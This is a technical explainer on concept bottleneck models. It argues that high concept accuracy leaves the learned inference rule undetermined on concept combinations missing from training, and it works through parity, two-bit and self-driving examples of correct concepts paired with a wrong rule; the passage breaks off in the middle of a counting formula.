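# Why accurate concepts in a concept bottleneck model do not guarantee the intended rule

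## How concept bottleneck models work and what concept accuracy measures

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of human-named concepts from an input such as a photograph, then predicts a label from those concepts alone. The usual example is a bird classifier. The model estimates from a photo whether the wing is red, whether the beak is hooked, and whether the belly has stripes, then picks a species using only those estimates. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model's explanation to a user is that the bird is a parrot because it has a pointed beak and red plumage.

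The concept extractor, generally a large neural network whose workings nobody can read directly, turns the photo into concept values. The inference layer, generally much smaller, turns those values into a label. The "bottleneck" is the restriction that information about the photo can reach the inference layer only as concept values. The two components are also commonly called the "encoder" and the "predictor". Some authors extend the abbreviation CBM to any model that works through concepts, including models trained without human concept labels.

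### Why researchers expected the design to be interpretable

By 2009, some systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already predicted human-chosen attributes first, then used them to predict the label. Neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and researchers came to see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the attribute-based design and argued that the trade-off was mostly avoidable. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training term that pulls each unit towards its concept.

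The experiments tested concept bottleneck models on two datasets. One was CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other was a set of knee x-rays, where the model had to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays. On the birds, the best of them misclassified 19.9% of test photos, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

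Koh and colleagues argued that concept bottleneck models are interpretable, using the example of a radiologist working with one. She can check whether the model predicted a narrow joint space, then change that value and see how the predicted grade changes. This allows explanations such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". Koh and colleagues noted that this interpretability depends on the predicted concepts matching the true ones, and they proposed to estimate the match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. They cautioned in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the held-out data are skewed.

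The argument places demanding requirements on the concept extractor but few on the inference layer. Changing a concept value shows how the inference layer uses it, but not whether the layer should use it that way. Concept accuracy is not meant to measure this either.

### Training

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for its true concepts, $y$ for its label, $g$ for the concept extractor and $f$ for the inference layer. The model's prediction is $f(g(x))$. The training loss adds a label term to a weighted concept term:

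$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ runs over training examples and $j$ over concepts. $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept losses. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network.

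Joint training minimises this sum over $f$ and $g$ together. The extractor is then trained on the labels as well as the concept annotations, which may distort its concept values in ways that make the labels easier to predict. Sequential training first fits the extractor using only the concept term, then fits the inference layer on the extractor's predictions, including its mistakes. Independent training also fits the extractor on the concept term alone, but it fits the inference layer on the true concept values from the annotations. At test time, the inference layer therefore has to use predicted values, which it never received in training.

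These choices involve trade-offs. On the birds, joint training gave a label error of 19.9%, against about 24% for the other two regimes. On the x-rays, independent training did slightly worse than the others without human intervention, but best once a human had replaced all ten concept values with the true ones. This makes sense, since its inference layer was trained on true values. Joint training also risks leakage, where the concept values carry information beyond what their names mean.

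The three bird models had nearly the same concept error, between 3.1% and 3.4%. In every regime, the inference layer has to match the labels of the training examples, and no term in the loss compares it with the rule its designers had in mind.

### Forms of inference layer

The simplest inference layer is a table of weights. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which has one weight for each attribute and species pair, or 22,400 weights for 112 attributes and 200 species. The model scores each species with a weighted sum of the concept values and predicts the species with the highest score. Anyone can look up how much "red wing" counts towards a given species.

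A linear layer gives each concept a fixed contribution regardless of the others, so it cannot represent some rules in which a concept's effect depends on other concepts. Suppose the input is two handwritten digits and the label says whether their sum is odd. If the first digit is 3, the sum is odd when the second digit is even, and even when the second digit is odd, so no single weight for that 3 works. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, handled tasks of this kind by putting weights on pairs of digits.

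Another option is a truth table, with one entry for every combination of concept values. Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Learning*, built a system that learns such a table for adding two digits. When the extractor outputs 3 and 5, the system returns the entry in row 3, column 5, which should be 8. Small tables are easy to inspect, but some tasks need very large ones. In one task that Bortolotti and colleagues used, each image shows two to four simple objects, each with 96 possible forms. A full table would need more than 85 million entries, so they split the inference layer into stages.

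The rule can also be a logical formula, such as "the label is 1 if and only if the sum of the digits is odd". Designers sometimes write the formula themselves and keep it fixed. When a system instead learns the rule from data, the learned rule can differ from the intended one.

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models and found that linear layers were by far the most popular choice for predicting the label from the concepts. Small neural networks are a common fallback when a linear layer is too weak, though they are harder to read. Koh and colleagues used a three-layer network for the x-rays.

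A simple inference layer does not guarantee that a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. Many recent models get their concepts from a language model and compute the concept values with a linear map from image features. If the inference layer is also linear, the two steps combine into a single linear map from features to labels. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, and the model still labelled over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class benchmark.

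### Interventions and out-of-distribution tests

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value, usually with the true value, and the inference layer predicts the label again. In the knee x-ray experiments, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Out-of-distribution testing evaluates a model on inputs that differ systematically from its training data, so patterns that held only in training stop helping. Koh and colleagues swapped the backgrounds in bird images, and Bortolotti and colleagues tested on digit combinations they had left out of training.

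### Concept accuracy and F1

Concept accuracy is the share of concept values that the extractor gets right. For $n$ test inputs and $k$ concepts, with $\hat c_j^{(i)}$ the predicted value of concept $j$ on input $i$ (after rounding a probability to yes or no),

$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat c_j^{(i)} = c_j^{(i)}\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

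The trouble with this number is that most concepts are absent from most inputs. Koh and colleagues put the average imbalance in the bird data at about one "present" to nine "absent". At that ratio an extractor that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. The F1 score corrects for this by ignoring correct "absent" answers. For a single concept, let TP be the number of inputs where the extractor correctly reports the concept, FP the number where it reports the concept wrongly, and FN the number where it misses it. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and F1 is their harmonic mean:

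$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

Studies then average over concepts, or over the values of a concept that has more than two.

If ten of 100 photos show a red wing, an extractor that finds six of the ten and raises two false alarms has an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 0.67. One that always predicts "absent" has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero. The choice of score also matters in real comparisons. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network after training, they got an accuracy of 91%, against 97% for the bottleneck model. The difference in F1 was larger, with 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the bottleneck model.

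Imbalance between concept states can make a useful extractor score lower than a useless one. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a bottleneck model to grade pain in sheep from the state of the eyes, ears and nose. Its concept accuracy was 0.801, below the 0.869 that always guessing the most common state would have scored. But the model picked out the rarer states that indicate pain at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates.

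Quirks in the annotations also affect both scores. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most photos of crows were labelled "black wings", every crow was counted as black-winged. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognised the species by any means could therefore look up its attributes and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining the wings.

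### What the scores never query

Concept accuracy and F1 compare the extractor's predicted concepts $g(x)$ on the test photos with the annotations $c$. Neither formula includes the inference layer $f$, so replacing that layer in a finished model with one that labels every bird a pelican would leave both scores unchanged.

Koh and colleagues tried a milder version of that swap in the paper that introduced concept bottleneck models. In their x-ray models, they replaced the three-layer inference network with a linear one. This could not affect the concept errors of the independent and sequential models, because the extractor's training never involves the inference layer. The label errors were also similar. But interventions worked less well with the linear layer, and they could not explain why. They concluded that label and concept accuracy "alone are insufficient" for judging how well interventions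 will work.

In joint training, the inference layer $f$ influences the extractor $g$. A different $f$ may therefore lead to a different $g$ and a different concept score, but the score still measures $g$.

Label accuracy measures the extractor and the inference layer together, so a fault in either can go undetected. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the concept supervision from their sheep model, concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109, but agreement with the correct pain labels did not change. Grading the inference layer alone requires feeding it annotated concepts directly, as Bortolotti and colleagues do when they report a separate F1 score for the learned rule.

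In their survey, whose sample grew from two papers in 2020 to 50 in 2025, Knab and colleagues still describe concept bottleneck models much as their inventors did, as a way to get readable explanations, intervene on concepts and debug errors. They write that a wrong prediction can come from poor concept detection or from "faulty reasoning over correct concepts", and they warn that the inference layer can rely on spurious correlations between concepts and labels. But they found that studies mostly report label accuracy, concept quality or response to intervention, and rarely how these interact. They also found no standard protocol for checking whether concepts mean what their names suggest.

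Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets come with concept labels. They propose synthetic benchmarks in which researchers choose the concepts and control the quality of the annotations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning, says that when a model learns its own inference layer, researchers have to check that layer as well as the concepts.

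Most published evaluations of concept bottleneck models check how accurately the model predicts the concepts. If a bird classifier scores close to perfect on that check, using clean annotations, we still don't know whether it uses the intended rule to classify birds from those concepts.

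## What it means for a model to have the intended concepts and the intended rule

Designers state their intended rule in terms of concepts such as "red wing", but a trained model takes pixels as input. To compare the model with the designers' intentions, Bortolotti and colleagues describe the model by two functions that take only concept values as input.

### The concept map and the learned rule

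The concept map, $\alpha$, relates the true concepts of an input to the concepts the model predicts. To find its value at $c$, take every input whose true concepts are $c$, run the extractor $g$ on each, and average the results:

$$\alpha(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid c}\big[\,g(x)\,\big]$$

If a digit reader recognises nine in ten handwritten 3s and misreads the rest as 8s, then $\alpha(3)$ assigns 90% probability to "3" and 10% to "8". Averaging over images of the same digit removes differences such as handwriting style, which affect the image but not the concepts. An extractor that never errs has the identity function as its concept map, so $\alpha(c) = c$ for every combination of concepts $c$.

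The learned rule $\beta$ is what the inference layer $f$ computes when concept values are definite, so $\beta(\hat c) = f(\hat c)$ when every concept in $\hat c$ has a single value with certainty. Extractors usually output probabilities, such as 80% for "red wing", and two inference layers that encode the same rule can turn the same probabilities into different predictions. They still agree on definite values, so $\beta$ is the right function to compare with the intended rule $\beta^*$, which maps true concepts to the labels the designers want. In digit addition, for example, $\beta^*(3, 5) = 8$.

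### Intended semantics

The obvious standard would be $\alpha(c) = c$ and $\beta = \beta^*$. Bortolotti and colleagues use a slightly looser one, because a model trained without concept labels has no information about what people call each concept. In their definition, a model has the intended semantics if

$$\alpha(c) = \psi\big(P_\pi(c)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(\hat c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}(\psi^{-1}(\hat c))\big)$$

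for all concept combinations. Here $P_\pi$ puts the concepts in a different order, and $\psi$ renames the values of each concept separately, always one-to-one. The learned rule has to undo both changes before it applies the intended rule. The changes then cancel, so $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta^*(c)$ for every combination, including those that never occurred in training.

One of their own models shows a harmless renaming. They trained it to add two handwritten digits without giving it concept labels, and it ended up with code 0 for the digit 4 and code 1 for the digit 3. Its learned table has a 7 in row 0, column 1. Given images of a 4 and a 3, the model therefore computes

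$$\alpha(4, 3) = (0, 1), \qquad \beta(0, 1) = 7 = \beta^*(4, 3).$$

The other eight digits also had their own codes, and after the researchers renamed all ten, the table was an ordinary addition table. If the model had combined the same codes with ordinary addition, it would have answered 0 + 1 = 1.

The definition excludes renamings that merge values. If an extractor gives 3 and 5 the same code, nobody can tell from the code which of the two digits was in the image. The definition also excludes renamings that mix concepts. For example, a bird model could have one unit for "red wing" and another that is on when exactly one of "red wing" and "hooked beak" is true. The two units together determine whether each concept is present, so a suitable inference layer could still pick the right species, but the second unit doesn't stand for any single concept. A user who read it as "hooked beak" would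 be wrong about every red-winged bird.

The definition still accepts many pairs of concept map and rule. For two concepts with ten values each, Bortolotti and colleagues' formula gives 2 × 10! × 10! acceptable pairs, or about 26 trillion. Full concept supervision leaves only one of them, since a model that answers "0" for a 4 now gets that concept wrong. A model with accurate, supervised concepts therefore meets the definition exactly when $\beta$ is the same function as $\beta^*$.

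### Right or wrong concepts, right or wrong rule

The concept map and the rule can each be right or wrong, and all four combinations can fit the same training data. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training set has no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Each model in the table below labels every training pair correctly. The last column shows its output for a 4 followed by a 3, a pair absent from the training set.

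| Concepts | Rule | What the extractor outputs | What the inference layer computes | Output for 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The digit itself | Whether the sum is odd | Odd (correct) |
| Wrong | Right | 0 for any even digit, 1 for any odd digit | Whether the sum is odd | Odd (correct) |
| Right | Wrong | The digit itself | "Odd" only if the first digit is odd and the second is even | Even (incorrect) |
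| Wrong | Wrong | 0 for any even digit, 1 for any odd digit | The first value minus the second | −1 (not a label) |

The subtraction model is Bortolotti and colleagues' own example of a model that gets both parts wrong.

This report concerns models with the right concepts and the wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues note that even if $\alpha$ is the identity, "the inference layer β might not match the ground-truth one". In their experiments, they often traced the mismatch to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on a rule much simpler than the intended one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* likewise warns that concept supervision can produce high concept accuracy without recovering the correct rule.

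The model in the table with the right concepts and a wrong rule would have a concept accuracy of 100%. Intervening on its concepts wouldn't help, because a person who checked the predicted 4 and 3 would find nothing to correct, and the model would still answer "even".

### How this differs from a reasoning shortcut

A model with the right rule but the wrong concepts has taken a reasoning shortcut. Most of the theory on this subject began with that case, in systems where designers write the rule and the model learns only the concepts.

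*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. Designers give a self-driving car a fixed, correct rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car's model is trained on images labeled with the correct action but not with concepts, and it learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, because the rule treats the two concepts alike, but when a pedestrian is ahead, the model wrongly gives a red light as the reason. If engineers reuse the concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies because it classifies them as red lights.

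Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that makes the training labels as likely as possible under the given rule, yet differs from the true concept distribution. More training images of the same kind can't rule out such a shortcut. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) demonstrated this in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* with a small task, in which a model predicts whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. The training data had no noise and covered all eight possible inputs, four for each label. An extractor can map each input to any of the four combinations with the same label and still predict perfectly. So 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic mappings fit the data, and only one has the right concepts. The model they trained on this task learned wrong concepts.

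Concept labels directly address the problem of a model learning the wrong concepts. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to distinguish the correct reading of the digits from wrong readings that fit the task labels equally well. A model with accurate concepts no longer has this problem, so any remaining fault is in its rule.

In a variation on the driving example, suppose a model recognises pedestrians and red lights perfectly but has to learn when to stop. If pedestrians in its training footage cross only when the light is red, it could learn to stop for red lights and ignore pedestrians. If a child then ran into the road at a green light, the model would recognise a pedestrian but keep driving. More data would help here, because one image of a pedestrian at a green light, labelled "stop", contradicts the learned rule. By contrast,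 no image labelled under the original stopping rule contradicts the model that takes pedestrians for red lights.

### How it differs from ordinary shortcut learning

In ordinary shortcut learning, a network relies on input features that correlate with the label without causing it. For example, a classifier might identify water birds by the water behind them. The model that ignores pedestrians also relies on a correlation in its training data, but this one is between two concepts that it detects correctly. Checking which pixels the extractor uses for "pedestrian" would therefore not reveal the problem.

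*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* discusses a borderline case from language models, citing Jiang and Bansal's (2019) finding that models trained on certain question-answering datasets often skip the intended reasoning steps and find the answer by matching keywords. The survey gives the example of a question asking in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model should first identify Tolkien and then look up his birthplace, but it could also reach "Bloemfontein" by matching the words "Orange Free State". The survey suggests that such failures may be related to having correct concepts and a wrong rule, but notes that nobody has yet made the connection precise.

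### Joint reasoning shortcuts

For models with a learned rule, Bortolotti and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ from a model that achieves the best possible likelihood on the labels but lacks the intended semantics. This covers the three faulty models in the table. Joint shortcuts include all ordinary reasoning shortcuts as well as others, and can be far more numerous.

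The definition is all-or-nothing, although in practice researchers use graded scores. A learned addition table for two digits has 100 entries, and one wrong entry makes the model a joint reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels perfectly. A joint reasoning shortcut can still predict correctly on new inputs. For example, the model in the table with wrong concepts and the right rule answers correctly for 4 and 3. But a model with the right concepts and a wrong rule mislabels every input whose concepts fall where $\beta$ and $\beta^*$ differ.

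### Two assumptions about the data

These definitions assume that the input determines its true concepts, so a good enough extractor could always recover them. They also assume that the true concepts determine the label, so $\beta^*$ gives exactly one answer for each combination of concepts. Both assumptions hold for adding clearly written digits, but they are harder to satisfy in medicine.

Suppose that some of the knee x-rays in Koh and colleagues' experiments are too blurred to show whether the joint space is narrow. If 60% of the blurred films come from knees with narrowing, an extractor can do no better than output 0.6 for each blurred film. Its average output for knees with narrowing will then be below 1, so $\alpha$ isn't the identity, and no renaming makes it so. By the definition, this model lacks the intended concepts, even though nobody could build a better one from the same films.

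Blurred films make it harder to tell whether the model's concepts are right, but researchers can still check whether its learned rule is wrong. They can feed the inference layer a definite "narrow joint space" and compare its answer with the intended one.

An incomplete concept list is more serious, because it affects $\beta^*$ itself. Suppose doctors grade arthritis partly by the alignment of the leg, which isn't among the model's ten concepts. Two knees with the same ten concept values could then have different grades, so no function of those values would reproduce the doctors' labels. Designers could let $\beta^*$ return probabilities instead, such as 70% for grade 2 and 30% for grade 3, but this weakens the theory. In the paper with the ambulance example, Marconato and colleagues showed that when concepts don't determine labels, the best-fitting extractors may all be uncertain ones that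 no mixture of definite solutions can reproduce. Eliminating the definite shortcuts would then not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues list their reliance on the two assumptions as a limitation and say that relaxing them is technically challenging.

A missing concept also makes it unclear what counts as a wrong rule. If alignment is not among the ten listed concepts, and poor alignment tends to occur with bone spurs, a model can predict better by giving bone spurs more weight than a doctor would. That rule is wrong if $\beta^*$ is meant to capture how doctors reason about bone spurs, but right if $\beta^*$ is meant to give the best possible prediction from the ten concepts. Designers have to choose one of these definitions before they can test whether a model has learned the intended rule.

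### Is there a single intended rule?

Even a rule that designers write down may not settle every case. For a dataset of real driving scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues list rules under which a green light implies moving forward, a person in the road implies stopping, and stopping implies not moving forward. Read literally, these rules contradict each other when the light is green and someone is in the road. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a simplified version in which stopping takes priority. Most people would agree with that choice, but the listed rules don't specify it.

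Nobody has written the full rule for the bird photographs. Koh and colleagues' data have one set of attributes per species, so they contain at most 200 of the roughly 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. Most of the others describe birds that don't exist and so have no correct species. Taken literally, the definition of intended semantics requires the right answer for every combination. It makes more sense to require the model to match the intended rule only on combinations that could occur and for which the designers have an answer in mind.

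The same approach works when experts disagree. If two radiologists would grade some combinations of findings differently, a model that agrees with either of them on those combinations hasn't clearly made a mistake. But the radiologists will agree on many other combinations, and a model that contradicts both of them there has the wrong rule. The intended rule is then a set of acceptable functions, and a learned rule fails if it lies outside the set. This test is weaker than comparing the learned rule with a single $\beta^*$, but it can still detect a model that ignores pedestrians.

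Designers may also specify only part of a rule. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a model built around a graph that shows which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each label. Designers can draw the graph themselves or have an algorithm find it. The graph guides predictions without strictly limiting them, so the model can still be used with an incomplete list of concepts. Designers can use such a graph to specify that wing colour should count towards a species and the background shouldn't, without fixing an answer for every combination of concepts.

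Whether a model has the intended semantics also depends on which vocabulary of concepts is taken as the true one. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that several sets of concepts, at different levels of detail, may suit the same task. For example, "even" and "odd" are good enough concepts for a digit when the task is to tell whether a sum is odd. If those are the true concepts, the model in the table that reduces each digit to 0 or 1 and then adds has the intended semantics, but if the true concepts are the ten digits, the same model has taken a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes the case where a model's vocabulary differs from the true one as open and so far unexplored.

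For models trained with concept labels, the annotations fix the vocabulary. If annotators recorded the ten digits, a model that reports only odd or even will have low concept accuracy. Changing the vocabulary also wouldn't correct the model in the table that has the right concepts and a wrong rule. It still gives the wrong answer whenever an even digit comes before an odd one, even if its concepts are described as "even" and "odd".

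## Why correct concepts leave the rule undetermined

The model that reads every digit correctly but labels 4 + 3 as even has no bug, and it has already reached the lowest possible loss, so longer training would not correct it. The argument for this has five steps, in which $S$ stands for the support, the set of concept combinations that occur in the training distribution.

1. The concept term of the loss compares $g(x)$ with the annotations. It contains the concept extractor but not the inference layer, so concept supervision can fix the concept map $\alpha$ but sets no condition on the learned rule $\beta$.
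2. The label term compares $f(g(x))$ with the correct label, but only on training inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model with definite concepts reaches the best possible likelihood exactly when $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta^*(c)$ for every $c$ in $S$.
3. If the concepts are correct, $\alpha(c) = c$, and the condition becomes $\beta(c) = \beta^*(c)$ for every $c$ in $S$.
4. For a combination outside $S$, no training example compares $\beta(c)$ with anything.
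5. So every rule that agrees with $\beta^*$ on $S$ reaches the same minimal loss, whatever it does elsewhere. If $S$ leaves out some combinations, the loss cannot single out $\beta^*$.

With $L$ possible labels and $m$ missing combinations, $L^m$ rules fit equally well, provided the inference layer can express them all. A more restricted layer, such as a linear one, may express only some of these rules, and the intended rule may not be among them.

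This argument applies to all three ways of training a concept bottleneck model. Independent training feeds the inference layer annotated concepts instead of predicted ones, but the annotations come from the same training examples, so they cover the same combinations of concepts. Annotating those images more carefully would make the concepts more accurate but would not add information about the missing combinations.

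### A two-bit example

Suppose the concepts are two bits and the intended rule is "exactly one of them is 1". The training data contain three of the four combinations.

| First bit | Second bit | In training? | Exactly one is 1 (intended) | First and not second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

The rule "first and not second" fits the training data perfectly but fails on the row missing from that data. A perfect concept extractor doesn't prevent this error, because it correctly passes on a 0 and a 1, and the inference layer then outputs 0 instead of 1.

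A linear layer computes a score $s = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$ and predicts 1 when the score is positive. With weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the three training rows score −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which are all on the correct side of zero. The missing row scores −1.5. No other choice of weights would do better, because for any linear score

$$s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1) - s(1,0).$$

To fit the training data, the first two terms on the right must be negative and $s(1,0)$ must be positive, so $s(0,1)$ is always negative. Every linear layer that fits the three training rows therefore gets the fourth one wrong. If the layer converts scores to probabilities with the usual sigmoid and assigns 95% probability to each training label, it assigns 99.985% probability to the wrong answer on the missing row.

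Complete data would have exposed this problem. No linear layer can label all four rows correctly, so if the rows were equally common, training accuracy could not exceed 75% and the designers would know to try a richer layer. With the fourth row missing, training accuracy is 100%.

A richer layer can express both rules, and the loss doesn't favour either, so which one the layer learns depends on the training method. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies which function of bits a network learns when training never covers part of the input space. An inference layer also takes bits as input when its concepts are correct.

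Each bit can be written as −1 or +1, and each function as a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Three simple kinds of network, trained by gradient descent, provably learn the function that fits the data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products. In experiments, one type of transformer tended to do the same. This preference is not universal. For example, it weakens at very large learning rates.

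In the two-bit task, the intended rule is $-x_1x_2$, which has degree two. The function $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ has degree one and equals the intended rule on all three training rows. On the missing row it gives −3, where the intended rule gives +1. A network biased toward low-degree functions would learn the wrong rule even though it could represent the right one.

Abbe and colleagues give a similar example with three voters and a majority rule. In the training data, the first two voters never both vote no. The lowest-degree function that fits is

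$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3\big).$$

The rule matches the majority on every training case. But if only the third voter votes yes, it gives +1, so the motion passes with one vote out of three.

### Two digits with 25 missing pairs

The parity task in which no even digit is followed by an odd one has a larger gap of the same kind. There are five even and five odd digits, so 25 of the 100 possible pairs are missing.

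Suppose the inference layer is a truth table with an "odd" or "even" entry for each pair of digits. With correct concepts, the training data fix 75 entries and leave 25 open. Each open entry can take either value, so $2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432$ tables fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is the intended rule. Another is the rule "odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even", which gets all 25 open entries wrong.

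This number measures how much the loss leaves undetermined. A trained model's chance of being right isn't one in 33 million, because training doesn't pick tables at random. A method that favoured symmetric tables, for example, would copy the entry for (3, 4) to (4, 3) and get every missing pair right. But that preference would have to come from the designers or the training method, since the labels don't supply it.

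### Why the concepts generalise when the rule does not

A model can learn to read digits almost perfectly from a training set that teaches it nothing about a quarter of the table, because every digit appears many times while 25 of the 100 digit pairs never appear. The dataset that Bortolotti and colleagues built for this task has 42,000 training pairs. If the 75 digit pairs that occur are equally common, each of them appears 560 times and each digit appears 8,400 times.

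The models in these experiments run the same extractor on each digit image separately, so they read a 3 the same way whichever digit is next to it. The extractor has already learned what a 3 looks like from thousands of other 3s, and an image pair showing 4 and 3 is new only as a pair. The truth table, unlike the extractor, takes the whole pair as input, and its entry for (4, 3) is separate from its entries for (4, 2) and (5, 3).

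This advantage depends on the extractor's design. In Bortolotti and colleagues' analysis, concept labels alone fix $\alpha$ only for the combinations that annotators have labelled, so guaranteeing correct concepts everywhere would require labelling every combination. Processing the digits separately removes that requirement. A bird extractor, however, processes the whole photo, so it could learn to infer a red wing from a hooked beak if the two always occurred together. Testing would then be needed to establish whether its concepts stay accurate on unfamiliar combinations.

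An imperfect extractor can also push the missing entries towards the wrong answer. In a truth table trained on predicted concepts, each training example changes an entry in proportion to the probability that the extractor gives to that entry's pair of concepts. Suppose the images show a 4 and an 8, so the label is "even", and the extractor gives the second digit a 99% probability of being an 8 and a 1% probability of being a 3. Training then nudges the entry for (4, 3) towards "even", although 4 + 3 is odd.

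These updates don't cancel out. If the extractor mistakes one even digit for an odd one, or the reverse, the sum of the digits it outputs changes parity while the label stays the same. So whenever misreading one digit turns a training pair into a missing pair, it pushes the table toward the wrong answer. Only misreading both digits, such as taking a 3 and a 4 for a 4 and a 3, pushes it toward the right one, and that happens much less often. Independent training avoids the problem by fitting the table on annotated digits, but it leaves the missing entries untrained.

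### Concepts that always occur together

The gap in the parity data is easy to describe, but correlations between concepts produce gaps that designers may not notice. Suppose a self-driving car is meant to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, but the two always appear together in its training footage. Two of the four combinations are then missing: a pedestrian without a red light, and a red light without a pedestrian.

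Let $c_1$ be 1 when there is a pedestrian and $c_2$ be 1 when there is a red light, and let the car stop when $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$ is positive. In the training footage both concepts have the same value $c$, so the score is

$$s = (w_1 + w_2)\,c + b.$$

The weights enter only through their sum, so the labels can constrain the sum but not how it is divided between the two concepts. The table below gives the scores for three ways of dividing a sum of 2, with a bias of −1.

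| Weights (pedestrian, red light) | Neither | Both | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −1 (go) | 1 (stop) | 1 (stop) | −1 (go) |
| (0, 2) | −1 (go) | 1 (stop) | −1 (go) | 1 (stop) |
| (1, 1) | −1 (go) | 1 (stop) | 0 (undecided) | 0 (undecided) |

All three models behave identically on the training footage. On the street, the first runs red lights, the second drives at pedestrians, and the third scores zero in both situations, which favors neither stopping nor going. With this bias and this sum, no split between the two weights would make the car stop in both of the last two columns, because the scores there are $w_1 - 1$ and $w_2 - 1$, which add up to zero and so can't both be positive. Weights of 2 and 2 would give the intended rule and would also fit the training labels, but the footage doesn't require the larger sum.

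Some training methods break the tie. Gradient descent that starts from equal weights changes both by the same amount, so it arrives at the even split, (1, 1). A penalty on squared weights also favours (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4. Abbe and colleagues' theory favours the even split for the same reason. A penalty on the weights' absolute values, which practitioners often use to keep explanations short, is the same for all three rows of the table, so it doesn't break the tie.

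Bortolotti and colleagues explain that full concept supervision doesn't guarantee a correct inference layer because concepts can be correlated. If two concepts are strongly correlated, the layer can use either one, regardless of which the intended rule uses. Koh and colleagues describe a similar substitution without treating it as a fault. In their example, a concept bottleneck model may predict the arthritis grade from swelling, which is highly correlated with the grade but doesn't cause it. As with the bone spurs, whether that makes the rule wrong depends on whether the designers want it to predict well or to follow a doctor's reasoning.

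In real data, two concepts seldom agree perfectly. If ten of 10,000 training images contain a pedestrian or a red light but not both, those ten distinguish the three models, and a model that minimised the loss exactly would have to label them correctly. But they contribute only a thousandth of the terms in the label loss, so a model that mislabels just those ten still has a training accuracy of 99.9%.

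### Counting joint reasoning shortcuts

So far the concepts have been correct. When a model has to learn its concepts from the labels as well, the training data leave far more open. Bortolotti and colleagues give a general formula for the number of joint reasoning shortcuts in which the concept map and the rule are both deterministic, meaning that each always gives a single definite answer:

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta^*(c)\ \text{for all}\ c \in S\big] \;-\; C.$$

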